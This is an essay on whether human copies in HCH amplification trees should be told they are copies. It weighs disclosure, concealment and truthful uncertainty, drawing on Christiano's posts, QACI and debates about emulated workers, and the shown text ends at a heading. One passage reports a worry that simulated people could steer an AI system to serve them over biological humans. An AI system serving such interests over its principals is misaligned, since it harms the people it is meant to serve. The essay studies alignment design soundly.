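# Should human copies in amplification trees be told that they are copies?

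## Trees of human copies and what their members could be told

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised procedure in which a person answers a question with help from copies of himself, each of whom can consult further copies. The idea comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, and serves there as a definition of a trustworthy answer. Its proponents hope that an AI system that gave the same answers as such a group of copies could know far more than any one person and still reflect the original person's judgment.

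Anyone who built such a group, or trained a machine to imitate one, would have to decide what to tell the copies. Copies have the original person's memories and will believe they are that person unless told otherwise. The operators could tell them they are copies, hide it from them, or arrange things so that nobody involved, including the original person, knows whether they are the original or a copy. The choice may affect how carefully the copies work and how far they trust their instructions. If the copies have experiences, whether it is acceptable to deceive them also matters. Few authors have addressed this choice directly, so much of the case for each option rests on experiments with people in comparable positions and on reasoning from the definition of HCH.

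### How the copies answer a question

The standard text on these trees is *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), a short post that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano first published in January 2016 and republished in 2018. He asks the reader to imagine a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. Given a question Q, the machine returns exactly the answer that Hugh would give to Q if he had the machine. The definition is deliberately circular. The Hugh whom the machine imitates also has the machine, so he can ask it questions and get the answers that another Hugh would give, and so on. Christiano called this the best way he then knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", but added that it had plenty of problems.

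Suppose a foundation asks Hugh whether to fund a trial of a new drug and gives him a day to reply. He cannot learn the pharmacology, the costs and the statistics in that time, so he sends separate questions to the machine, including whether the trial as designed would give a clear result. The copy who gets that question splits it again and asks, among other things, whether the trial is large enough. The copy who gets that one in turn asks another copy whether 200 patients, half on the drug and half on a placebo, are enough to detect a fall in the relapse rate from 30 to 20 percent.

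This last copy, three levels below the man at the top, can do the calculation alone. With 100 patients in each group and the conventional 5 percent significance threshold, the trial would detect a difference of that size a little less than 40 percent of the time. It would need nearly 600 patients to reach the usual target of 80 percent. So he writes that 200 are too few, the copy above him reports that the trial is too small, and the copies pass their answers up until Hugh advises the foundation to ask for a bigger trial or not to fund this one.

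The 200-patient question does not mention the foundation or its decision. In the basic scheme, a copy sees only the question passed down to him and the answers to any subquestions he asks. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Alex Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes a stronger version in which the copies can also talk to one another directly and write to a shared memory. In both versions, the branching structure of questions, subquestions and answers is called an amplification tree, after iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for training AI systems in rounds. In each round, many copies of a weaker assistant work together, and their joint answers help train the next assistant.

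Christiano had described much the same idea earlier on the reference website Arbital, in *Implementing our considered judgment*. Let J be a machine that gives an answer to every question, and let R(J) be the answers Hugh would give if he could consult J while thinking. J is his considered judgment when J = R(J), meaning that consulting J leads him to the same answers J already gives.

At least one such J always exists if its answers may be partly random. There may be several, and some could be bad. A commenter on Christiano's post, cousin_it, imagined an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer, which would satisfy the equation. Christiano agreed that the definition does not pick out a single tree unless the chains of questions end.

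### How many people are in the tree

The same commenter wanted to know what HCH could do with limited resources, and proposed a tree with ten levels in total, in which each person thinks for one day and can make ten queries to the next level. If everyone uses all ten, the tree holds

1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000,000 = 1,111,111,111 people.

One member of the tree is the original, biological Hugh, and the other 1,111,111,110 are copies of him. Nine in ten members are on the lowest level and have nobody left to consult. Together the members do about three million years of work, but the original experiences only his own day because his machine replies at once.

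Christiano guessed that a somewhat stronger tree of about this size could start without calculus and work out general relativity, but he said that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it objected that one day is too short to become fluent even in calculus, and asked what a typical day would look like for people at different levels. Nobody in the thread took up the question. The original spends his day on a decision that a foundation is waiting for, while a copy on the bottom level may spend his on one line of arithmetic whose purpose he cannot guess.

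The 1.1 billion figure is the number of places in the tree, and the number of separate minds at work could be lower. Many branches may need the same fact about sample sizes. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the research organisation Ought, describes storing each answer and reusing it whenever the same input comes up again. One copy's day of work could then provide the answer at thousands of places in the tree.

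### Run copies and predicted copies

Christiano's definition requires the machine to imitate Hugh perfectly but does not specify how. The machine could emulate his mind, so that for each question an emulated Hugh wakes up, reads, thinks and writes. This member of the tree is a run copy, and he may have experiences. The machine could instead predict what Hugh would write, not necessarily by running his mind, much as a close colleague can often guess his reply to an email. This member is a predicted copy.

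Most discussion of feasible versions concerns prediction. For a prediction algorithm P, Christiano defines HCHᴾ as P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. He also defines a variant in which a market makes the predictions. A detailed enough forecast of a person might involve much of the computation that makes up a mind, so the boundary between the two kinds of copy is blurred. What anyone owes to a copy depends partly on which kind it is.

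For both kinds of copy, the answer depends partly on the wording that accompanies the question. A run copy starts from Hugh's mind at the moment of copying, and everything he does afterwards follows from that mind and what he reads and sees. If he first reads that he is a copy, he answers the question about 200 patients believing that he is one. With a predicted copy there may be no reader, but the predictor still has to forecast Hugh's response to a particular situation, and the wording determines which one. The predictor has no definite question to answer until someone specifies the task framing, which is what Hugh has just heard about who is asking, why, under what conditions, and what happens afterwards.

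Another commenter on the 2018 post, Rafael Harth, pointed out that HCH is a family of schemes, with a different member for each choice of human and each length of time that human gets to think. The task framing is a similar parameter, though Harth did not list it. In the Arbital essay, Christiano writes that answers depend on him and his environment as well as on the question. He stipulates that both stay fixed, so that each decision is "the same two days unfolding over and over again" with a different question. Read literally, this fixes the framing too, so the original and every copy get identical instructions.

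Let H(Q, F, J) be Hugh's answer to question Q under framing F, with the machine J available to consult. Suppose the operators give the original the framing O and the copies a different framing C. The machine's answers then satisfy J(Q) = H(Q, C, J), while the original gives the foundation H(Q, O, J), which may differ. The machine would still be consistent with itself, but it would return what Hugh says under the copies' framing, which need not be what he would say under the original's.

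With predicted copies, the framing can also come from the training data without anyone choosing it. In the procedure on Arbital, the machine usually predicts what Christiano would say. About one time in a hundred, it instead has him answer a question himself, with its help, and adds his answer to the log it uses to make predictions. All the logged answers therefore come from a man who knows he is the human original. Christiano does not discuss what this implies for copies, but it seems to follow fairly directly that the predictor learns how he answers as the original. It would have to extrapolate to predict how he would answer on learning that he is a copy, unless the operators added answers he gave while imagining that he was one.

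How much a change of wording would matter is an empirical question, but there is reason to expect it to matter more in a tree than in an ordinary organisation. A thousand employees will react to the same memo in different ways, and some of their reactions cancel out. In HCH the same man reads the same words in every position. If a framing led him to skip a check on one question in a hundred, about 11 million answers in the full tree would go unchecked for the same reason. Ought notes that a wrong answer from the middle of a tree can spoil the final one if the people who use it are not careful, and in HCH those people would have read the same framing.

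Christiano thinks a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect the human's interests. What a copy believes about his situation could affect how guarded he is.

This does not carry over directly to every AI system modeled on HCH. Zhu warns against picturing humans in the boxes of the tree. In iterated amplification, each member is an AI assistant that is supposed to stay open to correction, and the trained systems need not reason like a tree of copies. The choice of what to tell a copy arises for the HCH ideal and for any scheme that runs or predicts a particular person. It also arises, in a weaker form, for the people whose answers start the training, since their instructions shape what the first assistant learns to imitate.

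### "Does Hugh^n know he's Hugh^n?"

That question appeared in 2018 under Christiano's post. The commenter Richard_Kennaway began with the puzzle of how the consulting ever stops. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, then a perfect imitation of Hugh must do so too, and nobody does any work. If the chain stops after n steps, then the nth copy, which Kennaway called Hugh^n, has answered unaided. Something must have made him act differently from the copy just above him, who has the same mind. Kennaway asked what the difference was, and then whether Hugh^n knows who he is.

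Another commenter, Vaniver, answered the first part. The copies differ because their questions differ. Hugh answers what he can and splits up what he cannot, so the pieces shrink until a copy can answer his without help. The copy with the 200-patient question stops because he can do the sum, whatever he believes about himself. Vaniver added that Hugh could send down a note of how far a problem has been divided, an idea that returns in the case for telling every copy. But a tree can halt whether or not its members know that they are copies, so the reply left Kennaway's last question open. Kennaway's follow-up was about the recursion, and Christiano answered other comments in the thread but not Kennaway's.

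His definition does not settle it either. Its central sentence describes how Hugh would answer "if Hugh had access to the question-answering machine". A man in that position who has heard nothing unusual correctly believes that he is Hugh. The next sentence restates the idea as Hugh being able to consult "a copy of Hugh", and a copy with the same belief is wrong. An engineer who worked strictly from the first sentence would reproduce Hugh's ordinary state of mind at every level, including the mistaken belief, while one who started from the second would notice that the copies could be told and would have to decide what to say. Both trees would count as HCH, because the definition contains no instructions to the copies.

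### What the operators could reveal

Copy status is only one of the facts at stake. For the copy with the 200-patient question, the operators could separately reveal or withhold:

- his copy status, meaning that he is a copy and not the flesh-and-blood Hugh;
- his depth in the tree, here that two other copies stand between him and the original;
- the number of copies, whether in the whole tree or at work on the same question;
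- the purpose of the question, which is to help a foundation decide about a drug trial;
- what happens at the end, for instance whether the operators will delete him, store him or let him carry on living once he has replied.

Some of these facts imply others. A copy who learns that he is three levels down also learns that he is a copy. But a man can know that there are 1,111,111,110 copies of him and still wonder whether he is one of them. His belief about whether he is a copy is a self-locating belief, which means it concerns which of several similar people he is rather than what the world contains.

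Ought's designs for trees of real workers show that, in practice, a worker can be given some facts about his situation without the others. The workers are ordinary people with 15 minutes each, so the question of whether they are copies does not arise, but the designs differ in what else they can see. In one, the workers take turns at a single problem, and each sees the previous partial answer and the number of turns remaining. Another gives every question a budget, part of which the worker can assign to each subquestion, so he knows how much help he can call on but not how many people are above him. Ought also allows a question to contain sealed references in place of data, so a worker can handle material that he never looks at. The trial question could arrive as a request to say whether one sealed number is large enough to detect another, with the worker free to open either. Ought also describes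 a command that lets a worker inspect the tree, possibly including the questions above his own.

Instructions can also unintentionally reveal facts. Ought describes a worker's job as returning whatever is most helpful to "the agent that instantiated you". This is a designer's description, but a copy of Hugh who read it in his instructions would have good reason to wonder who had instantiated him.

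### Three policies

The comparison below covers three ways of handling copy status. In each, the operators can decide what to tell members about the other four facts, except where those facts would reveal copy status.

Disclosure means telling a copy that he is a copy. The man who receives the 200-patient question first reads that he is a copy of Hugh, while the original at the top either reads no such statement or reads that he is the original. Framings O and C therefore differ in at least that sentence.

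Under concealment, the copy believes he is the original. The operators can say nothing and leave him to infer this from his memories, or they can lie, for example with a note telling him that he is the flesh-and-blood Hugh and that the machine in front of him contains the copies. Both count as concealment, although many people would judge them differently. If the operators give the original the same text, O and C are identical, and the text is true when the original reads it but false or misleading when a copy does.

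Truthful uncertainty also gives everybody the same text, which says that the reader may be the original or one of the copies. To make that true, the operators must show the message to the flesh-and-blood Hugh as well, in circumstances he cannot tell apart from a copy's. Sending it only to copies would be a form of concealment. The condition is harder to meet with purely predicted copies, because if no copied mind ever runs, only the original reads the message.

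## The case for telling every copy

The main argument for telling every copy is that the copies could then do better work. People in a group can do their part better if they know what it is, and almost every member of an amplification tree is a copy with a small part. Nobody has tested this on copies, so the argument rests on reasoning about the procedure and on a few remarks by people who have designed or discussed such schemes.

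### One question, two beliefs

Take the copy who has to say whether 200 patients are enough to detect a fall in the relapse rate from 30 to 20 percent. If he believes he is the original and his client's only adviser, the question will look oddly narrow. He may wonder whether relapse is the right thing to measure, whether a fall to 20 percent is realistic, or whether anyone should run the trial at all, and a conscientious adviser would look into all of it. He can make ten queries. In the ten-level tree, he and everyone below him number 1,111,111 people, so redoing the whole problem could use up about 3,000 years of work, much of it on questions that copies elsewhere are already answering.

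Now suppose he has read that he is a copy three levels down, and that the copy above him wants to know whether the trial is large enough. He can leave the choice of outcome to others and do the calculation. He would probably also write a fuller answer, because the copy above sees only what he writes, and a bare "no" would waste most of his work. A better reply would give the number of patients needed, nearly 600, and mention that this assumes nobody drops out. If another branch has found that 15 percent of patients usually leave such trials, the copy above can then raise the number to about 690 without asking again.

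A man with a question-answering machine may also be tempted to type in the question he was given unchanged, and if every copy did so, none of them would work on it. Kennaway's own solution, in the thread under Christiano's post, was that Hugh must never use the machine as a first resort and may ask it only questions "smaller" than his own, in some ordering where a chain of ever smaller questions has to end.

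Vaniver suggested that a copy who is stuck could send back a message saying so. In Vaniver's example, Hugh is trying to prove a mathematical conjecture and asks for three lemmas, smaller results that would help. The copy working on the first lemma splits it again, gets back a mixture of proofs, disproofs and "indeterminates", and decides what to ask next, so failure is an ordinary result. A copy who hasn't been told, and who thinks a foundation is waiting for his advice, might be reluctant to return nothing and offer a guess instead, which the copy above could mistake for a calculation.

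Vaniver thought the note Hugh could send down with each question might include not only the depth but "the whole stack trace so far", a programmer's term for the full list of tasks that led to the current one. The purpose was to catch circular questions, which the drug trial could easily produce. The number of patients depends on how small a benefit the trial has to detect. That depends on what benefit would justify the expense, which includes the cost of the trial, and that cost depends on the number of patients. A copy who sees only the last question will ask how many patients there are, and the circle starts again. With the full list, he would notice that the question is already on it and report the problem upwards.

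### How much of this requires knowing that he is a copy

Vaniver did not argue for disclosure, and most of the advice would be just as useful in a tree of strangers, such as the ones Ought designed. The operators could give Hugh a short handbook saying that his question may be part of a larger one, that his reader will see only what he writes, that he should divide a question before asking the machine for help, and that "I could not do this" is an acceptable answer. All of this would also be true for the original. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing the procedure rather than from knowing that he is a copy.

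The depth and the list of earlier questions are harder to share with Hugh without revealing that he is a copy. He knows that the machine answers as he would, so if a question reaches him with three others above it, all in his own phrasing, he will probably realize that he is a copy. To keep him from knowing, operators would have to pretend that strangers had asked the earlier questions, or withhold the list and lose its protection against circular questioning.

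The pretence would also deprive the tree of the one benefit that does depend on copy status. A deceived copy can still know that copies of Hugh answer his questions, but he can't know that a copy of Hugh will read his answer. A copy who knows this need not explain what a placebo group is, can use his own abbreviations, and can guess which mistakes his reader will miss, because he would miss them himself. A copy who thinks he is writing to the foundation may spend part of his day on an introduction for people who know no statistics. Telling him would save that effort, though probably less than the handbook would save. Experiments with ordinary workers can partly answer whether knowing the purpose of the question also helps.

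### A scheme that needs a user who knows

In one relative of HCH, the user cannot do her part without knowing the plan. The question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, is a proposal by Tamsin Leake of the alignment research group Orthogonal for giving a very powerful AI system a goal. The system should choose the action that scores highest under rules that a trusted person would write if she had as long as she wanted to think. Leake, in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, builds the scheme up as a conversation between characters from a Japanese animated series. In outline it works like this:

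1. Before anyone launches the AI system, the user's computer generates a very large file of random data. She reads it immediately.
2. If the file looks like noise, she is in the ordinary course of events and the launch goes ahead.
3. The system's goal refers to a different course of events, identical up to that moment, in which the file contains a question instead of noise. This is the "counterfactual" in the name.
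4. In that course of events the user sees the question, thinks for about a week and saves an answer in a form that the system can recognise.
5. Her answer can be the finished scoring rules, written as mathematics. It can also be an instruction to go through the same week again with her notes in the file. The next version of her starts from the same state of mind, reads the notes and carries on.
6. Once one of them returns finished rules, the system looks for the action that scores best under them.

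The AI system does not need to emulate all these weeks because it can make informed guesses about what the user would write. The later versions of her may therefore be predicted copies. Because the week comes before the launch, the system cannot pressure her to give a convenient answer.

Leake's condition that the user must understand the whole scheme follows fairly directly from steps 4 and 5. Someone who opened a file and found a strange request in it, without knowing the plan, would probably call technical support, because she would not know that she could reply by asking for the week again.

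Nobody has to tell the user which situation she is in, because she can work it out from the file. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Leake and Persson suggest "return a good scoring of actions" as the first question, with zeros filling the rest of the file. The phrase has 32 characters of eight bits each, so a random file would begin with it about once in 2²⁵⁶ (roughly 10⁷⁷) attempts. The user can rule out chance, although a colleague could have written the same file as a practical joke.

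This is disclosure without a separate message to the copies. In the terms used earlier for HCH, the original's framing O and the copies' framing C are identical until the user opens the file, and by then she has already learned everything she needs to interpret it. Operators of an HCH tree could do the same by teaching Hugh in advance how a question to a copy differs from one to the original.

QACI is weaker evidence about what an HCH copy has to know, because its user must write formal mathematics and decide whether to call on further versions of herself. She could hardly do that without understanding her situation, but the HCH copy with the 200-patient question can give a useful answer in plain English even if he is wrong about who he is.

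Leake also addresses an obvious worry about disclosure. One character asks what happens if the user goes mad on realising that she exists only inside an AI system's hypothesis. Another, who has just explained to her friends that they are fictional themselves, replies that some people understand such facts well enough to act correctly even then, and that she is one of them. Her claim covers only suitable people, and she offers no evidence for it beyond her own confidence.

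Leake has a safeguard against individual mishaps, such as a truck hitting the user during one of the weeks. The user can arrange many calls to herself in a branching graph, so that later versions notice when one returns nothing coherent and continue from the others' work. This would help much less against a breakdown that the discovery itself causes. Every version makes the same discovery in the same state of mind, so if it unsettles one, it may well unsettle them all.

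### An original who agrees beforehand

One response is to make sure the discovery comes as no surprise. The following version for HCH is extrapolated from Leake's design. Before any copying, the operators show Hugh the entire plan, including the number of copies and what will happen to each after he answers. Hugh then rehearses. He receives questions with no context, answers them for a reader who will see nothing else, practises reporting failure, and settles on conventions such as always putting the assumptions after the figure. Some practice questions begin with the words "you are a copy". The operators make the copies only if Hugh agrees to go ahead after rehearsing.

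Each copy would remember studying the plan, rehearsing it and agreeing to it. When he reads that he is a copy three levels down, he learns his place in an arrangement he already knows. The memory should at least reduce the shock and spare him from having to decide whether to believe a bizarre message from strangers. Whether his memory of agreeing binds him is a separate, moral question.

Preparing the original before copying would also save a great deal of time. If each of the 1.1 billion copies needed half an hour to absorb a briefing, the briefings would take about 63,000 years in total. A full year of preparation by the original, shared among the same number of copies, would take less than 0.03 seconds per copy. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), a forecast by the economist Robin Hanson of a society of emulated human minds, or ems, makes the general point that training takes little time per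 copy when one person trains before being copied.

The moment of copying also matters. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, which discusses Hanson's book, describes an employer who gives an em one good night's sleep, or one holiday, and then starts every working copy from that rested state. The operators of a tree could likewise copy Hugh on a morning when he was rested and had just confirmed his decision. But if he had private doubts when he was copied, all the copies would start with them.

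Rehearsal is limited because the man who practises reading "you are a copy" knows that it is false. He can find out how well he works without context, but he can only imagine how he will feel when the sentence is true. The same limit applies if the operators use his practice answers to train a predictor, since he would be pretending to be a copy when he gave them.

### Who would volunteer

An informed volunteer has to be willing, and a sensible person might not be. Hugh would be agreeing that a billion people with his memories will each do a day's work, often on something trivial, and that the operators may then delete them.

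Hanson thinks many people in his imagined society would accept such terms. Most ems are temporary copies. An em starts the day by making "spurs", copies who do one task and then retire or end. Many of these tasks take the copy about an hour, and spurs do most of the society's work. An employer pays a half or a third as much for a job by using a spur, but nobody learns from doing it. Hanson's ems keep careful records of their copying, so a spur normally knows what he is. He does not regard his ending as death, and the em who made him sees the spur as a part of himself that he has chosen not to remember.

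Selection is the reason to expect this attitude. In Slate Star Codex's version of the argument, it hardly matters whether the attitude is philosophically correct, because some ems will hold it, and they will be the ones who volunteer for short tasks and outcompete the others. This forecast comes from economic theory, and there are no ems to test it on. It also assumes that many originals compete and that employers can watch their copies work. The designers of an HCH tree, however, would choose one person, perhaps only once, and might have little evidence except what he told them.

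The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book on Econlib in 2016, argued that employers free to copy anyone they like would choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. His reason, given in Bet On It's *Robin's Turing Test*, is that docile slaves are more profitable, because their owners do not have to spend anything on frightening them into obedience. He told Hanson, in an exchange quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, that if he was right about this, at least 90 percent of the book's details were wrong, since they assume that ems behave like ordinary humans.

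After reading about the economics of slavery, Hanson wrote in *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias that he could find no rationale for expecting all ems to be slaves, and even less for expecting them to be so docile that they lack human-like personalities. He also thought docility made little difference to most of his book.

It would make a large difference to HCH. An employer who wants a surgeon copied a thousand times cares mainly about the surgery, but the builders of a tree want the original's judgment, and a trait that makes him easy to recruit could distort it. If one branch of the drug-trial problem has to decide how much an extra year of life is worth to the patients, a man who does not mind ceasing to exist tonight may be a poor person to ask. Docility would also undermine the intended benefits of disclosure, because an uncomplaining copy is less likely to tell the copy above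 him that a question makes no sense.

Caplan's objection is strongest if willingness and servility go together, but they need not. People volunteer for risky medical research because they think it worthwhile, and nobody takes this as a sign that they would obey any order. Hugh could likewise agree because he cares about the result and still be stubborn about everything else. Much of the reluctance would presumably come from the prospect of deletion, which is separate from disclosure. If the operators promised to store the copies or let them go on living, they could also recruit people who do mind being deleted.

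Operators who tell every copy would still need someone who can read that he is a copy and then spend the day calmly on a sample-size calculation. That requirement leaves fewer candidates, and the person chosen may be less wise or less expert as a result. Operators who hid copy status could choose the best judge they could find, regardless of how he would react to being told.

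## The case for concealing it

The main argument for concealment is that operators who use the tree to get the original's own judgment have a reason to keep the copies in his state of mind, and he does not think he is a copy. Concealment also gives operators a wider choice of people, and it may be kinder not to tell the copies. Researchers also often withhold facts from the people they study. Nobody seems to have set out this case in full. The material for it comes from the definition of HCH, a 2012 discussion of an earlier proposal by Christiano, and ordinary research practice.

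### Whose judgment comes out of the tree

In another wording of the HCH definition, also published under the name paulfchristiano, the machine imitates "what the human would do if asked that question". The only condition is that somebody asks him. If a copy has also just read that he is a copy, his answer shows what Hugh would say after hearing both the question and that extraordinary news.

Whether Hugh thinks he is a copy hardly matters for the 200-patient question, because the calculation is the same either way. But a copy working on another branch of the drug-trial problem has to put a value on an extra year of a patient's life. Suppose Hugh would say $50,000 on an ordinary day, but $100,000 if he expected the operators to delete him tonight, because a year of life would then seem more precious. If the drug would cost $80,000 for each year it adds, it is worth testing at the second figure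 but not at the first. The original Hugh would receive the $100,000 figure, with reasons in his own style, and could not tell that it came from a frame of mind he has never been in.

Concealment would prevent this. If the operators give everyone the original's framing, so that C = O in the earlier notation, the machine returns exactly what the original would say himself.

Christiano once gave a reason to expect that people's answers would change if they learned they were copies. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) proposes giving an AI system whatever goal a hypothetical person would eventually settle on. The definition combines a mathematical description of someone's brain with an imaginary computer of unlimited power. When a reader questioned how such a person would behave, Christiano replied that the person would soon realise, from the apparently infinite computing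 power around him, that his situation was hypothetical. He added that making this discovery himself would change his views on the moral relevance of people in hypotheticals.

Another reader raised the related worry that, if people's real values are largely selfish, the simulated people might direct the AI system to look after them instead of the biological humans outside. Something similar could happen in a tree whenever a question touches Hugh's own interests, such as whether he should risk his reputation by opposing a popular trial. A copy who knows he is a copy has no reputation outside the tree to lose, but one who believes he is the original will protect Hugh's reputation as if it were his own.

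### When fidelity requires a lie

The operators can meet most of the fidelity argument's requirements by saying nothing. They give the original a question and a machine without telling him whether he is a copy, so they should not tell the copies either. Assuring only the copies that they are flesh and blood would make their framing differ from his almost as much as disclosure would, and such an odd message might start them wondering. The operators would have to lie only if a copy of Hugh asked whether he was a copy. They would truthfully tell the original "no", and they would have to give the copy the same answer for his day to go on as the original's would.

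Christiano dealt with a similar problem on Arbital without lying to the human. In the first version of his procedure, the human trains the predictor by answering random questions. Nearly all of these are meaningless, so a sensible one would be as surprising as flipping 100,000 coins and finding that they spell out a question about scientific method. Christiano thought the human might correctly infer that "something fishy is going on". The human's behaviour after that would be hard to predict and essentially impossible to test. Christiano therefore drew the training questions from the predictor's guesses about which questions come up in real use, so that the human would regularly receive questions like the one about 200 patients as part of normal work.

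A predictor trained in this way forecasts what Hugh would write on a normal day. If it does so without running a mind, concealment deceives nobody, so the fidelity argument looks very strong, at least on questions where learning that he is a copy would change his answer. Concealment does leave a copy with a false belief if he is run as a mind.

One objection to concealment is that Christiano wanted HCH to specify a person's "enlightened judgment", and a judgment that depends on a false belief about who one is does not sound enlightened. A defender can reply that the original's figure of $50,000 rests on true beliefs about himself, and that the copy's false belief is only a means of reproducing it. That seems a fair answer if the operators want the original's present values. It is weaker if they hope the tree will improve on those values, because Hugh might learn something from finding out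 that he is a copy. For example, if he had always assumed that emulated people do not matter, he would have good reason to reconsider.

Operators could also seek fidelity without concealment by telling a copy what he is and asking him to answer as he would have that morning. He remembers the morning well and could probably report that he would have said $50,000. But on a hard question he had never considered, he would have to predict his own thinking instead of just thinking about the question, and he might get it wrong. How much the fidelity argument adds to the case for concealment depends largely on how well people can set aside the news that they are copies, which nobody has measured in copies.

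The argument also depends on keeping the original ignorant. Suppose Hugh has read that the operators will make 1,111,111,110 copies of him and tell them nothing. Every copy will remember reading this, so the operators hide very little by staying silent. Telling a copy that he is the original wouldn't reassure him either, because he knows that any copy would be told the same. The original and the copies would still share a state of mind, which is all that fidelity requires, but each would be unsure whether he was the original. To make each copy confident that he is the original, the operators would have to keep the plan from Hugh before copying him. They would also need a cover story about the machine, since a man who uses it all day will want to know how it works. They could truthfully call it a prediction program if it only predicts, but not if it runs copies.

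### The prisoner and his question

The 2012 proposal included an informal example involving 100 years of thought. The reader whose worries prompted Christiano's remark about hypotheticals pictured this as kidnapping someone, putting him in a box and telling him to spend the rest of his life on a moral question with an obvious answer, such as "Should we cure Brad of cancer?" The prisoner might become resentful, fall mentally ill after ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite. The reader thought a simulation started from a snapshot of the prisoner's brain would feel the same way.

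The reader did not think the obvious remedies would work. Entertainment might distract the prisoner from the question or change his values. If the simulation was going to stop as soon as he found the answer, he might dwell on his coming death.

The objection applies even if no one suffers. The AI system in Christiano's proposal could reason about what the person would write without running his mind, but if he would answer out of spite, an accurate prediction would include that spiteful answer. Predicted copies in a tree could give bad answers for the same reason. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a critical response to the 2012 plan, describes the people in that plan as "human uploads", meaning minds that run on computers. An upload's misery would matter in itself, as well as for its effect on the answer.

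Christiano replied that the person would have unlimited computing power and could use it to make himself comfortable. His first acts would probably include creating an extremely pleasant environment and a community to work with, made up of emulations of himself or other people. A follow-up comment warned that this freedom was dangerous. The person's early choices about his surroundings could affect all his later ones, and designing a world from scratch might change his character as much as an untested psychedelic drug. He would also be tempted to enjoy himself and put off the problem indefinitely.

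A copy in HCH could not improve his own world. His machine only answers questions, so it cannot change his room or lengthen his one day. His only possible company is other copies, and in the basic scheme he cannot chat with them. Any time he spent on his own comfort would leave less for the sample-size calculation.

The short day removes much of the original complaint, though. A hundred years is about 36,500 days, and most people can tolerate a dull task and no company for one day. The operators could also design a comfortable room once and use it for every copy. The copy's lack of control even protects him from the character changes the follow-up comment described, because he has neither the means nor the time to remake his life.

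### What not knowing would spare him

Concealment can prevent only the distress of learning that one is a copy. Boredom, isolation and a locked door are just as unpleasant for a copy who thinks he is the original, and perhaps more so, because he has no explanation for them. If he tries to phone his wife at lunchtime and can't get through, he may think someone has kidnapped him, whereas a copy who knew his status would understand why the call failed.

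A copy who learns what he is might grieve for the life he remembers, including his marriage and his home, because it belongs to someone else. He might also dread the end of the day. A copy who isn't told expects to go home at six o'clock, so he has no reason for grief or dread.

A copy's dread comes from what the operators plan to do to him, and they can change that plan. If they stored the copies or let them go on living, they would have much less to hide. Even if they still deleted them, they could end every copy's day at a fixed hour, whether or not he had finished, so he would gain nothing by delaying his answer. They could also tell a copy what he is without telling him what happens afterwards, although he would probably ask.

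The grief is harder to prevent by changing the arrangements. A rehearsal before copying, as described in the case for disclosure, might soften it, but the original Hugh cannot rehearse a plan that the operators are hiding from him. They would have to choose between preparing him for the news and trying to keep it from ever reaching him.

Distress gives operators a stronger reason to lie than fidelity does. Silence protects a copy only while he suspects nothing. Once he begins to wonder, an operator who refuses to answer will probably frighten him more, and only a convincing denial will calm him. If he later discovers the truth, he has to cope with both the news and having been deceived.

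If Hugh knew the plan before he was copied, concealment would do little for his peace of mind. The original and the copies would all remember the plan, and each could spend the day wondering whether he was the one who would go home. Telling each of them which he was would at least spare the original this worry, and it might be easier on some of the copies too.

Every version of this argument relies on a guess about how bad the news would be. The 2012 objection is a thought experiment about a prisoner, and the effect of the news would depend heavily on Hugh's temperament. Someone like Hanson's imagined short-lived workers would need no protection from the truth, while a man with young children might be unable to work after hearing it.

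### What blinding can justify

Researchers sometimes keep a fact from people because knowing it would change the results, a practice called blinding. The reasoning for concealment in HCH is similar, although the comparison does not come from the literature on these trees. A copy who knows he is a copy might, for instance, make less effort because he has no future and shares responsibility with a billion others. Operators who want to see his normal work would then have a reason not to tell him.

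The foundation's drug trial would probably use blinding itself. If the 100 patients on the placebo knew that they were on it, some might drop out, look for another treatment or report feeling worse, and the trial would then measure the effects of this knowledge along with those of the drug. So the researchers do not tell patients which group they are in. The patients do know that they are in a trial where half of them will get a placebo, and they have agreed to this. Nobody assures a patient on the placebo that he is taking the drug. A tree that followed the same rules would tell Hugh that he might be a copy, but not whether he is one, so this kind of blinding does not support making him believe that he is the original.

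Some psychologists have gone further. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, a participant judged the lengths of lines alongside people who secretly worked for the experimenter. These people sometimes all gave the same wrong answer, to test whether the participant would go along with them. The experiment could work only if the participant believed they were ordinary volunteers, so Asch misled him and explained the deception afterwards. This is a closer precedent for lying to a copy, although a copy deleted at the end of the day would never get the explanation.

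Asch, though, was studying how people behave under pressure and did not need correct answers from them, whereas the foundation needs good advice. His reason for deceiving people applies to HCH only if the operators want Hugh's undisturbed answer even when a better-informed one is available. The fidelity argument depends on the same premise, so the comparison with experiments like Asch's adds little independent support.

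Researchers also blind people whose judgment they rely on. The specialist who decides whether each patient has relapsed often does not know who received the drug, because hopes for the treatment could affect borderline decisions. Examiners may mark scripts without seeing the names for a similar reason. A copy is more like the specialist than like Asch's participants, since his job is to give a sound answer. Not knowing helps the specialist and the examiner judge better because the hidden fact has no bearing on the question they are answering.

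By that standard, there is a reasonable case for hiding copy status from the man who must value a year of a patient's life. His own prospects are irrelevant to the patients and might distort his figure. The case is much weaker for the man with the 200-patient question, who would write a more useful answer if he knew who would read it.

Even the specialist knows that someone is hiding the treatment groups from him, and usually why. He can agree to this and still do his job properly. Hugh could also agree to work without knowing whether he was a copy, but if he agreed to a plan to convince him that he was the original, he would not believe it when the plan was carried out.

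## The case for leaving each person truthfully unsure

Leaving each person unsure is honest only if the flesh-and-blood Hugh sometimes takes a copy's place and reads the same message (a "real sitting"). Nobody seems to have published a full defence of this policy for amplification trees, but its central idea resembles a fix that Christiano sketched in 2016 for a related problem. Philosophers have argued since the early 2000s about what a person in this position should believe.

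### A button for strange situations

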